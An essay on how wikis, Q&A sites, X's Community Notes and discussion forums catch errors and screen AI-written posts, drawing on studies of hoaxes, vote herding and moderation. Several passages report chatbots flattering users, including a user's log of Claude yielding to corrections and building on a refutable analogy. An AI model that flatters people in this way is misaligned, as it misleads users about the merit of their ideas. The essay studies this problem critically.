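Only 8% of hoaxes survived the first day, but those that did had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. One hoax, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, was so elaborate that editors gave it "good article" status, which it kept for about five years.

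The table leaves out hoaxes that editors never found, so the true detection rates are lower by an unknown amount. Editors certainly missed some. When the researchers ran a detection program over Wikipedia's history, it flagged an article about a popcorn entrepreneur called Steve Moertel. An editor confirmed the hoax and deleted the article, which had been up for almost seven years.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether ordinary readers could spot a hoax by reading it. They took 64 hoaxes that had fooled the patrol, paired each with a genuine article of similar appearance, and asked paid online workers which of the two was fake. The workers, who could not search the web, chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, although the hoax was usually the longer article in these pairs.

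The researchers' program scored 86% on the same pairs, but it had information that the workers lacked, such as the creator's earlier edits and how often other articles had mentioned the subject. Using only the article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than chance. Wikipedia's patrollers can search the web, follow the references and look up who wrote the article, so the site's success with hoaxes doesn't depend on readers recognizing a hoax just by reading it.

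A theory written with an AI assistant and posted to a forum is likely to be long, fluent and neatly formatted, and those qualities misled the workers. A reader who skims it and finds it impressive has contributed very little, and the author should give more weight to someone who has looked up a reference or run the calculation.

Appearance can also lead editors to mistake genuine articles for hoaxes. Among articles flagged as hoaxes, the genuine ones looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the fakes did. The researchers suspect that administrators rely heavily on formatting to judge whether an article is true. That would disadvantage newcomers who have something accurate to add but don't know the house style.

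### Old errors get less attention

Patrollers check new edits, but a statement can also lose its support without being edited, as when a journal retracts a paper that Wikipedia already cites. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Of these, 71.6% needed repair because an editor had cited the paper either before its retraction or afterwards without a warning. The citations that needed repair lasted a median of 3.68 years.

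That figure covers only repairs that an ordinary reader would see, where an editor had removed the citation or added a warning in the text. The researchers did not count the marks that a program called RetractionBot adds to retracted papers in the list of references, so some attentive readers had a warning much earlier. The delay also varied by subject. In the physical sciences the median was 228 days, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

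Editors repaired citations sooner when RetractionBot had marked them, as one would expect if editors mainly lack a prompt to check. They were slower when other academics had cited the retracted paper more often. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors may hesitate to challenge a source that seems authoritative. If so, Wikipedia falls short of tempered equality in these cases, because a paper's reputation protects it from challenge even after the journal has retracted it.

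Contradictions between articles are also easy to miss, since an editor would have to read both. The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, describes research in which an AI system called CLAIRE searched for conflicting statements and passed them to people to judge. At least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia contradicted another fact there. Experienced editors using the tool found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time. Most of these errors had presumably been visible for a long time, but editors had no reason to compare those particular pages.

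Wikipedia's editors catch most hoaxes within an hour but take several years to catch a citation to a retracted paper, so even within one community with one set of rules, the speed of correction depends on the type of error. A new forum post probably resembles a new Wikipedia article more than an old citation, because members see it near the top of a list for a day or so before it sinks. An author who has had no objections after a week may conclude that the idea has survived scrutiny, even though members stopped looking at it after the first day or so.

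### What happens to comments on Stack Overflow

On Stack Overflow, programmers post answers to questions, and others can comment underneath to say that the code has a bug or no longer works. The error stays until someone edits the answer. The author can do this, and so can any user with more than 2,000 reputation points, which people earn by contributing. Other users can suggest an edit for review.

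*RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) gives an example of an outdated answer that was eventually corrected. In 2011 someone answered a Python question with code that used a module called "compiler". In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 no longer supported the module and named the replacement. The corrected code appeared in September 2022, more than three and a half years after the comment.

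Researchers have published very different figures for how often comments lead to corrections, mainly because they count different things:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that somebody edited after any comment | 4.6% |
| Answers that somebody updated after a comment called them obsolete | 20.5% |
| Requests for an update that somebody dealt with, by an edit or a reply | about two thirds |

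The lowest figure, from *Towards Better Answers* (2024), understates how well Stack Overflow fixes errors, because most comments don't ask for a correction. Many thank the author or ask a question, and there is no reason to expect an edit after those.

In another respect the same figure is too favorable, because an edit that follows a comment may have nothing to do with it. Shanto and colleagues manually checked 1,000 cases from Python answers in which an edit followed a comment, and found that the comment had caused the edit in only 143.

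The 20.5% figure is a better guide for factual corrections. In *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) searched for comments containing words such as "deprecated" or "outdated", then read a sample until they had confirmed 669 obsolete answers. Users had updated 20.5% of them. When users did react, they took 118 days on average. The researchers also looked for cases where the asker had moved the "accepted" mark to a newer or corrected answer, and found none.

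Some of the answers that nobody updated were still useful. An answer that is obsolete in the latest version of a programming language may be right for someone using an older one, and that person can see from the comment which version they need. In other threads, a user posted a new answer and left the old one unchanged.

The most favourable figure comes from *A Study of Update Request Comments in Stack Overflow Answer Posts* (Sheikhaei, Tian and Wang, 2023). According to Shanto and colleagues' summary, about half of the study's 1,221 hand-labelled comments asked for some kind of update, and users addressed roughly two thirds of those requests. But clarifying replies counted as addressing a request, as edits did, and more than 30% of the requests were still open after a year.

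Comments that stay in the comment section are easy to overlook. *Are Comments on Stack Overflow Well Organized for Easy Retrieval by Developers* (2021) reports that 87% of comments have a score of zero and that Stack Overflow hides 4.4 million of them by default. Even a comment that readers plainly think is important can stay there. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* (2019) shows an accepted answer with a score of 376, under which a comment pointing out a flaw had a score of 1,135.

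By Longino's conditions, Stack Overflow has a good venue for criticism and fairly clear standards, since code either runs or doesn't, but its uptake of criticism is weak. This is a bigger problem for later visitors, who may copy the top answer without ever seeing the objection, than for the post's author, who only has to read the comment under their own work. A forum that finds errors without fixing them is therefore still useful to someone who wants an idea checked, provided they are willing to make the correction themselves.

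### Notes that need agreement from both sides

Community Notes, on the social network X (formerly Twitter), has a stricter procedure. Volunteers write short notes for posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who have usually disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

The rule applies the point about biased advisers by requiring approval from some of the raters least inclined to accept a note.

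In a 2024 study by Allen, Desai and colleagues in the medical journal *JAMA*, experts judged 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about Covid-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Vaccines are a subject with good sources to cite, so the figure may not hold for notes about political disputes or breaking news.

But most notes never appear. In 2025 the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, analysed about 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and March 2025, and found that X had shown fewer than 10% of them to the public. The notes X showed in 2025 took about 14 days to appear, on average. That was much faster than in the programme's first years, but most people who see a post do so within a day or two of its publication.

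Publishing only a small share of notes is not necessarily a fault, because some notes are wrong, duplicate others, or object to jokes. But a correct note can also go unpublished if too few people rate it or if one side refuses to call it helpful. X's rule therefore makes published notes quite trustworthy, while failure to be published is almost no evidence that a note is wrong. An author whose post has no note has learned very little about whether the post is accurate.

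### Does opposition help?

Community Notes uses disagreement to filter criticism. Disagreement might also improve the criticism itself, and some evidence from Wikipedia suggests it does. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated editors' political leanings from how much they contributed to conservative and liberal articles. They then compared the quality of articles written by different mixtures of editors.

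Wikipedia articles by balanced teams of strongly conservative and strongly liberal editors were better than those by editors who all leaned the same way. The pattern was clearest for political articles, but it also held for social issues and science. On the articles' discussion pages, the polarised teams had longer and more competitive debates than teams of moderates, kept more to the substance, and appealed more often to Wikipedia's policies.

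The researchers observed teams that had formed by themselves, so articles that attract both sides may differ in other ways too. They measured quality on Wikipedia's grading scale, which rewards coverage, structure and sourcing but does not directly measure whether the statements are true. The discussions still suggest how opposition might help. An editor who expects a hostile reader has to find a better source, and Wikipedia's existing policies give both sides a way to settle the dispute.

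Other research on Wikipedia attributes more of its improvement to exclusion. The Signpost's *How English Wikipedia drove out fringe editors over two decades* (2023) describes the argument, made in an *American Political Science Review* paper, that the encyclopedia improved as editors gradually reinterpreted its neutrality rule and supporters of fringe views left or lost influence. On this account, Wikipedia became more reliable partly because there was less disagreement from those supporters.

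The two findings are compatible if opposition helps only among people who accept the same standards. A conservative and a liberal can argue for weeks over how to describe a tax cut and still agree on which newspapers count as sources. When someone rejects those sources altogether, the others have little evidence that person would accept. This is a problem for people with unconventional theories, because a community may either answer their arguments or exclude them as it has learned to exclude others like them, and few will know in advance which to expect.

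### Arguing over a logic puzzle

Experiments on group reasoning show more clearly how disagreement corrects mistakes, because the right answer is known. Many use a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose the cards they must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other".

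Most people choose E, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7. The 4 cannot break the rule, whatever is on its other side, but the 7 breaks it if there is a vowel on the back. People who get this wrong are looking for cards that fit the rule instead of cards that could break it. The participants whom Batista and Griffiths' chatbot misled with the numbers 2, 4, 6 had a similar problem.

When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to American students in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. If each student had a 9% chance of finding the answer, about 40% of groups that size would include someone who had it before any discussion. The groups therefore seem to have done more than adopt their best member's answer, but the 9% is imprecise because only 32 students worked alone.

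Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber use results like these in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) to argue that reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people. On their theory, people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons for their own views but fairly demanding when they judge someone else's. People who disagree in a group therefore test each other's reasons, while someone thinking alone, or with an assistant that agrees, misses that test.

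In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether groups converge because their most confident member wins. They gave individual participants a written argument against the answer they had chosen, with no sign of how confident anybody was. Many participants switched from a wrong answer to the right one, while barely anyone switched from right to wrong. The most confident participants were about as likely to change their minds as the least confident.

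This is encouraging for written criticism on a forum, where the author often knows nothing about the critic. It may also explain why contradiction had so little effect in Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, where the chatbot gave examples but no reasons.

The results apply best to questions like the card puzzle, whose answer people recognise as correct once someone explains it. Programming bugs and faulty steps in short proofs are often like this. Quarrels between friends usually aren't, and it may take a specialist to tell whether a long theory of quantum gravity is right.

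None of the benefits in this research came from rudeness. Feng Shi and colleagues found that articles were better when the debates about them were competitive but kept to the substance. Trouche, Sander and Mercier gave participants arguments on paper, without attributing them to any particular person.

### A mistaken claim about the Erdős problems

Mathematics should suit this kind of criticism, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, maintains a website that lists them and records which are solved.

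In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Bloom publicly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed a problem as open if he did not personally know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found existing papers that solved the ten problems. Weil deleted the post.

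The correction met all four of Longino's conditions. Bloom could reply where the claim appeared, and the person who made the claim withdrew it. Both sides agreed that finding an old proof is different from producing a new one. An academic with a website could correct an executive of a large company. Anyone could also easily check Bloom's reply against the older papers.

But Weil's post had a large audience and concerned a list that one attentive person knew better than anyone else. Someone who posts a 40-page proof under a pseudonym has neither advantage. As on Wikipedia, an error that many people saw was corrected quickly, but we can infer little from this about claims that hardly anyone reads.

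AI models have since produced original solutions to Erdős problems, and the website has become one of the places where people examine them. Each problem has a page with a comment thread where mathematicians and amateurs post proposed solutions. Others look for gaps in the argument, earlier papers that already contain the result, and loopholes in the wording of the problem. Many of the AI proofs come in a form that a computer can check step by step, which leaves commenters more time to look for earlier papers and loopholes.

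Even a flawless proof needs review, because it can solve a different problem from the one intended. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved Problem 124 as the website stated it, and a computer confirmed the proof. Bloom then explained that Aristotle had solved one version of the problem but not the harder version that appeared in an earlier paper. The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public list of AI contributions to the problems that records such qualifications, including cases where an older solution turned up later.

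### Three withdrawn manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript.

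The wrong sign came to light within a day of publication, but OpenAI did not say who found it, so it is unclear whether this was a success for public scrutiny. It could have been found by an outside mathematician, OpenAI's own staff or another AI model. The three withdrawals that day also do not give an error rate for the collection, because nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts carefully by then.

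## Whom does gatekeeping keep out?

A forum can only correct ideas that its members get to read. Many newcomers' posts never reach them because of gatekeeping, in which moderators reject a post or a person before anyone has discussed the content. People with a theory that a chatbot has praised are especially likely to be rejected this way, because the forum doesn't know them and the chatbot has often written much of the post.

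### Chatbot-approved ideas at LessWrong

Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that the site was getting 10 to 20 new users a day who described themselves as case studies in discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a language model. Raemon added that the posts generally looked AI-generated. The evidence was usually a conversation in which the user had prompted the model into playing an AI that had become aware.

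Another member suspected that chatbots were telling people to post on LessWrong and spent 20 minutes checking. The chatbots consistently recommended the site. LessWrong therefore probably receives more than its share of these posts, so its numbers are a poor guide to how common such experiences are.

LessWrong's staff review a newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, although software now makes many of the decisions. Since 2023 the site has put most rejected submissions on a public page, usually with a reason. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, anyone can search that page for good posts that the moderators rejected by mistake. Authors can appeal by messaging the moderators or raising the matter in a monthly open thread.

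A typical entry on the page is *Created a new ethical framework*, by an 18-year-old engineering student. The framework draws on "objective truth, set theory mathematics and psychological biology". The student says the ideas are their own and that AIs such as Claude did the writing. They asked for opinions and criticism because the framework had already survived "stress tests" by the most advanced versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT.

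The student followed the common advice to look for critical strangers after an assistant has approved of an idea. LessWrong rejected the post under its rule against work that a language model has generated or heavily assisted, and the stated reason did not concern ethics or set theory.

Another rejected post, Coetzee's long paper *Sycophancy Is Layered*, describes his attempts over several months to stop Claude from flattering him. He banned a list of phrases and ran a program that blocked any reply containing them. He reports that the flattery then took other forms. Claude gave way when he corrected it, and later built an analysis on an analogy of his that a one-line check would have refuted. He logged seven such lapses and says that he, not Claude, caught all of them.

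Coetzee's paper is much more careful than Raemon's description would suggest. Coetzee admits he studied one user and one family of models with no comparison group, and he proposes a controlled experiment that could prove him wrong. He also discloses that Claude helped write the paper. LessWrong's software rejected it with a one-line message about AI-assisted work.

The paper has a weakness that a reader could have pointed out in a few minutes. If Claude had noticed a lapse before replying, it would probably never have reached the log, so the score of seven to nil is weak evidence of how often Claude notices its own lapses. That comment would have given Coetzee something to fix, but the line he received didn't depend on the quality of his results.

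LessWrong's stock reasons were once more informative. In 2023 moderators could tick boxes for muddled reasoning, ignoring earlier discussion of the topic, or an introduction that hid the main point, and each box sent the author a longer explanation. Moderators often added their own messages. An author can learn from these reasons because they describe faults in the post, whereas the newer notices mostly concern how the author produced the text.

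### Forums that refuse the whole category

One LessWrong member has suggested that people who have had these experiences with chatbots should talk them over on Reddit, where standards are lower. But parts of Reddit turn them away too. The moderators of r/accelerate, a community that wants AI to advance faster, announced that they had been quietly banning people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had "created a god or become a god". 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reports that they had banned over 100 people.

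Those moderators like AI, so opposition to the technology can't explain the bans. They blamed the chatbots, which one moderator called "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for flattery). They also called the people they banned "schizoposters". A quiet ban probably protects the other members, but it gives the banned person at most an insult, not an explanation of what is wrong with their discovery.

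Physics Forums, a long-running discussion site, has a broader rule that is older than chatbots. It limits discussion to mainstream science, meaning topics found in textbooks or reputable journals. That excludes personal theories, whether or not an AI helped to write them. Someone with a new theory of gravity can use the site to learn why the standard theory works, but can't ask its physicists to find the mistake in the new one.

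### A minute per post

Moderators say they do all this because a chatbot can produce a long theory in minutes, while a reader may need hours to find out what is wrong with it. LessWrong's moderators have said they get about a dozen obviously AI-written posts a day and spend 5 to 15 minutes in total skimming and rejecting them, or roughly 25 to 75 seconds per post. If a careful reading and a written reply took two hours per post, the same dozen would take 24 hours, a full day's work for three people.

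When one member objected to the site's hard line, a moderator linked to 12 submissions from the previous 12 hours and invited the member to work out which had any merit.

The same argument has broken out on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a daily reader complained of 15 to 20 posts a day, most of them by new users and with long, vague titles, and asked the forum to delete any that were entirely AI-generated. A commenter explained that an ordinary post takes much longer to write than to read, so its existence used to be a sign that somebody had made an effort, which gave members a reason to pay it some attention. AI-generated posts take up members' attention without being a sign of similar effort.

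Others in the discussion thought that voting could solve the problem. They expected posts that are hard to assess to get few votes and sink, and noted that readers can already see the estimated reading time, the author's voting record and a label for AI text. Readers could also ask a language model to pick out the posts worth opening. This would require no work from the moderators, but somebody still has to cast the first votes, and the reader who complained used to be one of those people. That reader wanted to give newcomers a chance but had found that opening their posts was usually a waste of time.

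Moderators therefore look for things they can check quickly, such as whether the opening paragraphs make a clear point, whether the author has written anything good before, and whether the text looks AI-generated. One LessWrong moderator said they discouraged newcomers from posting fiction because they couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a story was any good and didn't have time to read it all. The moderator wanted authors to post something easier to evaluate first.

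Some of these shortcuts reveal more about an idea than others. A muddled opening is at least part of the argument. An AI-text detector helps identify bad ideas only if people who have them let chatbots write for them more often than people with good ideas do. That was probably true when few competent writers drafted with chatbots, but the difference shrinks as more of them do. One LessWrong member already assumes that a large share of the site's posts had AI help.

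### LessWrong's rules for AI text

LessWrong adopted its first detailed policy on AI-assisted writing in 2025. Established users could get help from an AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and avoided the usual style of an AI assistant. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least one minute on every 50 words. First-time writers could not use any AI text.

Moderators enforced these rules fairly consistently against newcomers and very inconsistently against everyone else. In March 2026 they replaced them with a policy that has three main parts:

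- Text that an AI wrote must go into a marked block that names the model. Light corrections don't count, but rewriting several sentences in a row does.
- Authors may use AI for research and to develop arguments, as long as they write the text themselves.
- The software that screens newcomers' posts for AI text now screens established users' posts too, with a lower threshold for rejection. It ignores anything inside a marked block.

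Newcomers still face a nearly complete ban, since the moderators say they are unlikely to approve a first post made up mostly of marked blocks. People who don't write English fluently can write in their own language and ask a model for a word-for-word translation.

The moderators mainly argue that readers need to know whether an author believes what the post says, and that an AI may have added claims or changed how certain the author's claims sound.

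An established AI researcher objected that the policy would put a humiliating label on good work. The researcher dictates a rough draft, has Gemini turn it into prose in the style of earlier posts, and edits the result. Several popular posts on the site were written this way. The moderators replied that cleaning up dictation was different, that these posts looked fine, and that the detector would not have flagged them.

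Critics took this reply as evidence that the moderators were really applying their own sense of what looks like AI text. A newcomer who used the same method would have no popular posts to point to. Moderators can reasonably trust people who have done good work before, just as mathematicians were willing to take OpenAI's 722 manuscripts seriously because of who had posted them. But the same text can then be considered when one author posts it and not when another does, which is in tension with the "tempered equality" that Longino asks for.

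Another user, who dictated posts and had Claude tidy them up, was two thirds of the way through a long series. This user saw no difference in quality and was dismayed at having to label it all. After rereading the tidied transcripts, the same user later reported that they were "basically useless" to anyone else and that nearly every sentence needed rewriting by hand. The user mostly blamed the dictation, which had left out explanations that other readers needed. This is only one case, but it supports the moderators' claim that people are surprisingly bad at judging their own AI-assisted writing.

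Another objection was that the policy treats skilled use of AI like careless use. Someone might spend weeks guiding an AI through serious research and then find the result in the same marked block as a theory that took ten minutes. A moderator answered that AI models could not yet do useful research on AI alignment without an expert, and that the expert could write up the results. That was a fair answer in early 2026, but it quickly became outdated. AI systems have since produced original solutions to Erdős problems, so at least in mathematics, AI authorship is now a much weaker sign that the content is worthless.

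### The EA Forum's labels

The EA Forum chose to label AI text instead of refusing it. Its first policy asked authors to disclose when an AI had written substantial parts of a post. The policy failed in two ways, according to the EA Forum (2026). People who had used AI only for research added unnecessary disclosures, and low-effort AI posts began with a statement that the author had substantially edited and endorsed the text.

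Since July 3, 2026, a commercial detector called Pangram has scanned each post, and the site has automatically labeled posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written unless their scores are low. The moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label, and they use broad bands to avoid relying on the exact score. Authors can see the label while the post is still a draft and can dispute it with the moderators.

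The moderators didn't want to ban AI text, because a ban would hurt writers who find AI helpful for getting their ideas across, and some readers don't mind it. They also didn't want to leave everything to votes, because some AI posts waste readers' time by looking worth reading until readers look closely and find a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas. The moderators can also move a poor post off the front page to the author's personal blog, where fewer people will see it.

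One user argued that the forum was measuring the wrong thing, because it would label a text that someone had checked claim by claim and rewritten many times with an AI, but not one that restated an AI's faulty research in the poster's own words. Another user granted the point about research but said that votes would deal with bad arguments. This user wanted to know whether there was a person to talk to, which votes could not reveal.

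They were arguing about different purposes. A label helps readers who want human company decide what to skip. It wasn't meant to identify false claims. The EA Forum's approach is still better than LessWrong's for an author who wants an idea checked, since the post goes up and somebody may read it. It may not get many readers, though, because some members have said that they skip anything with a label.

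### Two kinds of mistake

A gatekeeper can let in nonsense or shut out sound work. Members who read the nonsense complain, but few people look through rejected posts, and a discouraged author may never come back. Moderators therefore hear far more about the nonsense they let in than about the sound work they shut out, and that alone could make them too strict.

LessWrong's moderators acknowledge that they will make mistakes and that they often disagree among themselves. They once let more weak posts through and relied on members to vote them down. Members could then correct the moderators' judgement, but many people read posts that did them no good, and those posts turned up in search results. The public list of rejections is meant to let outsiders scrutinize the moderators' decisions without those problems.

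LessWrong's list of rejected posts allows some scrutiny. One member who opened it reported that their eyes hurt and that their respect for the moderators had increased. But a quick look confirms only that many of the posts are bad. No published source appears to measure how many rejected posts were sound, at LessWrong or any of the other forums.

That missing number affects whether rejected posts are worth assessing. Suppose, for illustration, that a forum rejects 12 posts a day, each would take two hours to assess properly, and one in 100 is sound. Finding one sound post would take 200 hours of reading, and few volunteers would think that worthwhile. If one in ten were sound, it would take 20 hours, and the forum would be rejecting more than one sound post a day.

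Moderators or outsiders could estimate the share of sound posts on LessWrong's list without reading everything. They could draw 100 posts at random and give them to people who know the subjects. If none of the 100 were sound, the true share would very probably be below about 3%.

AI-text detectors also make errors. In *A Constructive Newcomer's Reflection on LessWrong's AI*, a new member describes a first post about transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. LessWrong did not approve the post, and the main reason it gave was that the style resembled AI text. Another newcomer reported that two commercial detectors rated three papers written without AI as 55% to 70% likely to be AI-generated.

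The EA Forum's moderators describe Pangram as remarkably accurate but give no error rate. LessWrong published about 500 posts in February 2026, so a detector that wrongly flagged even 1% of human writing would flag roughly five innocent authors in a month like that. An established author will probably write to the moderators and sort it out, but a newcomer may conclude that they aren't welcome.

Honest authors also run more risk than dishonest ones. The student with the ethical framework and Coetzee both told readers that an AI had helped them write. Someone who removed the obvious signs of AI and kept quiet would have had a better chance of getting through. The rule may filter out candid beginners more reliably than people determined to deceive.

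Some people don't try to post. An EA Forum member whose job takes more than 60 hours a week wrote that the choice was often between writing an idea up with a chatbot and not writing it up at all. After about six years in the community, they felt increasingly alienated by the hostility to AI text and had been posting less. Elsewhere in the discussion, a newcomer welcomed giving new people a chance. Someone replied that they wanted stricter rules for that very reason, because AI posts were drowning newcomers out.

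Both complaints could be justified. Strict rules shut out newcomers who depend on AI, but when the rules are weak, other newcomers get overlooked. Nobody on either forum has shown which group is larger or has more to offer.

### What happened to Wikipedia's newcomers

Wikipedia has better evidence on rejection because it records every edit and what happened to it. In *Don't Bite the Newbies* (2011), Aaron Halfaker, Aniket Kittur and John Riedl analysed 400,000 revisions to see what people did after another editor reverted, or undid, their work.

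The researchers found that reverts strongly discouraged people from contributing but also helped editors improve, and that Wikipedia gained more good work this way than it lost by driving people off. Reverts did the most damage when a much more experienced editor reverted a newcomer.

Halfaker and other colleagues studied the longer-term effects in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013). Wikipedia's editors had responded to its rapid growth with stricter quality control and software for quickly rejecting bad edits. The number of active editors then fell for years. The researchers attributed this mainly to a sharp drop in the share of newcomers who stayed, and identified the strict standards and the rejection software as key causes. They also found that the community's written rules had become harder to change, especially for newer editors.

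Today's forums are in a similar position, with a flood of new contributors and new automatic filters. The Wikipedia results partly support the use of such filters, since rejecting bad work improved the encyclopedia overall. They also suggest that a forum can come to depend on a shrinking group of regulars without anyone intending it.

But a revert is a milder rejection than a refused post. Someone whose edit is reverted can usually see who removed it, read a short reason, ask about it on a discussion page and try again the same day. Much of the learning that Halfaker and colleagues found may depend on those opportunities. If so, a forum that is as strict as Wikipedia but doesn't offer them would discourage contributors and lose most of the improvement in their work.

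### A limit on papers

Scientists have the same problem with their own writing. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their papers on arXiv, a public server, before journals review them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), called the limit a stopgap in response to AI.

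Submissions to the preprint server rose to a record 42,152 in October despite its author cap, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The growth evidently doesn't come only from a few people who each submit many papers.

Unlike a detector, this kind of limit doesn't require anyone to guess whether AI wrote a text, and it gives careful authors who use AI the same allowance as those who don't. It also makes authors choose their best work, which shifts part of the sorting from the moderators to them. It would do much less for LessWrong, where the trouble comes from many strangers with one post each. A limit on length might work better there, because a short post takes less time to read and is harder to pad.

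### What does a rejected author learn?

The amount of explanation in rejection notices varies widely. LessWrong rejected one post for two stock reasons: it did not quite meet the site's high bar for new users, and the site did not accept work that relied on a language model. The space for a fuller explanation contained only "N/A". An author who believes they have made a breakthrough can read such a notice as a complaint about formatting.

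In a longer notice, LessWrong admitted that its moderators receive AI essays every day and "don't have time to review them all thoroughly". This confirms a confident author's suspicion that nobody has engaged with the theory. The author would be right to treat such a rejection as almost no evidence against it. The rejection keeps the post from spreading but doesn't lower the author's confidence, and the author can still go back to the chatbot and ask what the moderators failed to understand.

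In the most useful notice, LessWrong warns that language models "tend to agree with you regardless of what you're saying" and lack the judgement to evaluate ideas. This addresses why the author believes the theory, though not the theory itself, because anyone who accepts the warning has to stop counting the chatbot's praise as evidence. The student whose framework had survived three chatbots' stress tests needed that warning, but the reason given at the top of the student's post covered only the use of AI in the writing.

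The same notice also discourages people who have developed ideas about philosophy, physics or AI in long conversations with a chatbot. It tells them that they will most likely not get approval on those topics and advises them to try much narrower ones. This prediction is probably accurate, but someone already suspicious of experts may see it as proof that the site has made up its mind.

Some rejected people say they want the criticism. In *Issue with AI alignment*, a newcomer whom LessWrong had turned away wrote on the EA Forum that anyone calling them a "nut job" was doing them a favour, but had to explain it in a way they could understand. They had posted to get feedback, which a personal blog would not have provided.

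A commenter in the EA Forum dispute made a similar case for replying. The commenter argued that people who are told they are wrong but never told why are stuck and keep spending time on the idea, which is a loss to them and to everyone else. That is true, but members of a forum that gets a dozen such posts a day can't write a refutation of each one.

A forum can write one explanation and send it to everybody. Raemon asked for a standard post that would talk these newcomers out of their delusions, and another member wrote a guide for people who think they have awakened their chatbot. A companion guide covers supposed scientific breakthroughs. Each guide had to be written only once, and moderators can link to it with no further work. Such a guide can explain why chatbots agree so readily and how to test for it, but it can't tell anyone which step of their theory fails.

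For that, the author has to make the theory easier to check. In its longer notice, LessWrong advises people to try again with something short that makes only their strongest argument. In its 2023 guidance, the site similarly warned newcomers not to write thousands of words only to hear that the post had one serious problem. A 40-page theory of everything will almost certainly go unread, but a stranger can examine one prediction or one line of algebra in a few minutes. Cutting the theory down that far is hard, and the moderators require the author to do it without the chatbot.

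## How do votes and pile-ons distort a forum's verdict?

An author whose post gets past the moderators will probably judge the response by how many people objected and how many votes the objections received. Both numbers can mislead. Most members see what others have written, and often how they voted, before responding, so a few early reactions can shape hundreds of later ones.

Readers can't tell from a comment's score how much voters copied earlier votes. A comment with 200 votes may have benefited from an early lead, or it may just be good. Researchers have had to interfere with the voting to separate these two explanations.

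### What one random vote does

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's *Social influence bias* (2013) describes a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news-discussion site. The researchers could not name the site for legal reasons, but MIT News reports that it worked much like Reddit. The researchers randomly gave some new comments an up-vote and others a down-vote, and left the rest alone for comparison. Any later difference between the groups had to come from that first vote, not from the quality of the comments.

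*Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013), a summary by one of the researchers, reports that the first person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. The up-voted comments' final scores were 25% higher.

After a down-vote, some readers down-voted the comment too and others voted it back up, and in the long run the two reactions cancelled out. Readers did not correct the up-votes this way. As the LessWrong post *Meta* points out, they down-voted the boosted comments no more often than ordinary ones.

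This suggests that one spiteful down-vote shouldn't sink a post with an unpopular idea. But much of the criticism on a forum comes as replies, and readers endorse a reply by voting it up. If someone writes "this is nonsense" and the next reader happens to up-vote it, the reply gains the kind of advantage that people in the experiment didn't correct. Herding can therefore exaggerate support for a harsh reply even where it does little lasting damage to the post.

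Taylor reports little evidence that the extra votes came from a different set of voters, such as generous people attracted by a visible up-vote. The random votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote, but the same groups of users also gave a larger share of up-votes, so at least some people had changed their opinion.

The size of the effect varied with the topic and with whether the voter was a friend or an enemy of the commenter. The 25% figure may therefore not apply to a mathematics forum, where readers can check a claim before voting. It could also be too low for sites that show high-scoring comments first, because many readers never scroll down to the others.

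### Does the crowd become less accurate?

The voting experiment can't show whether copying makes a group wrong, because no one can say what score a comment deserves. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) used factual questions with known answers. Their 144 participants estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw either the average of the other people's estimates or every individual estimate, while a control group saw neither.

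Lorenz and colleagues found that people's estimates moved closer together without the group's error getting smaller. The range of estimates narrowed so much that the truth tended to end up near its edge, which made the group a worse guide for an outsider. People also became more confident without becoming more accurate.

An author who posts on a forum and sees 30 confident people roughly agree may reasonably assume that the truth lies somewhere among their opinions.

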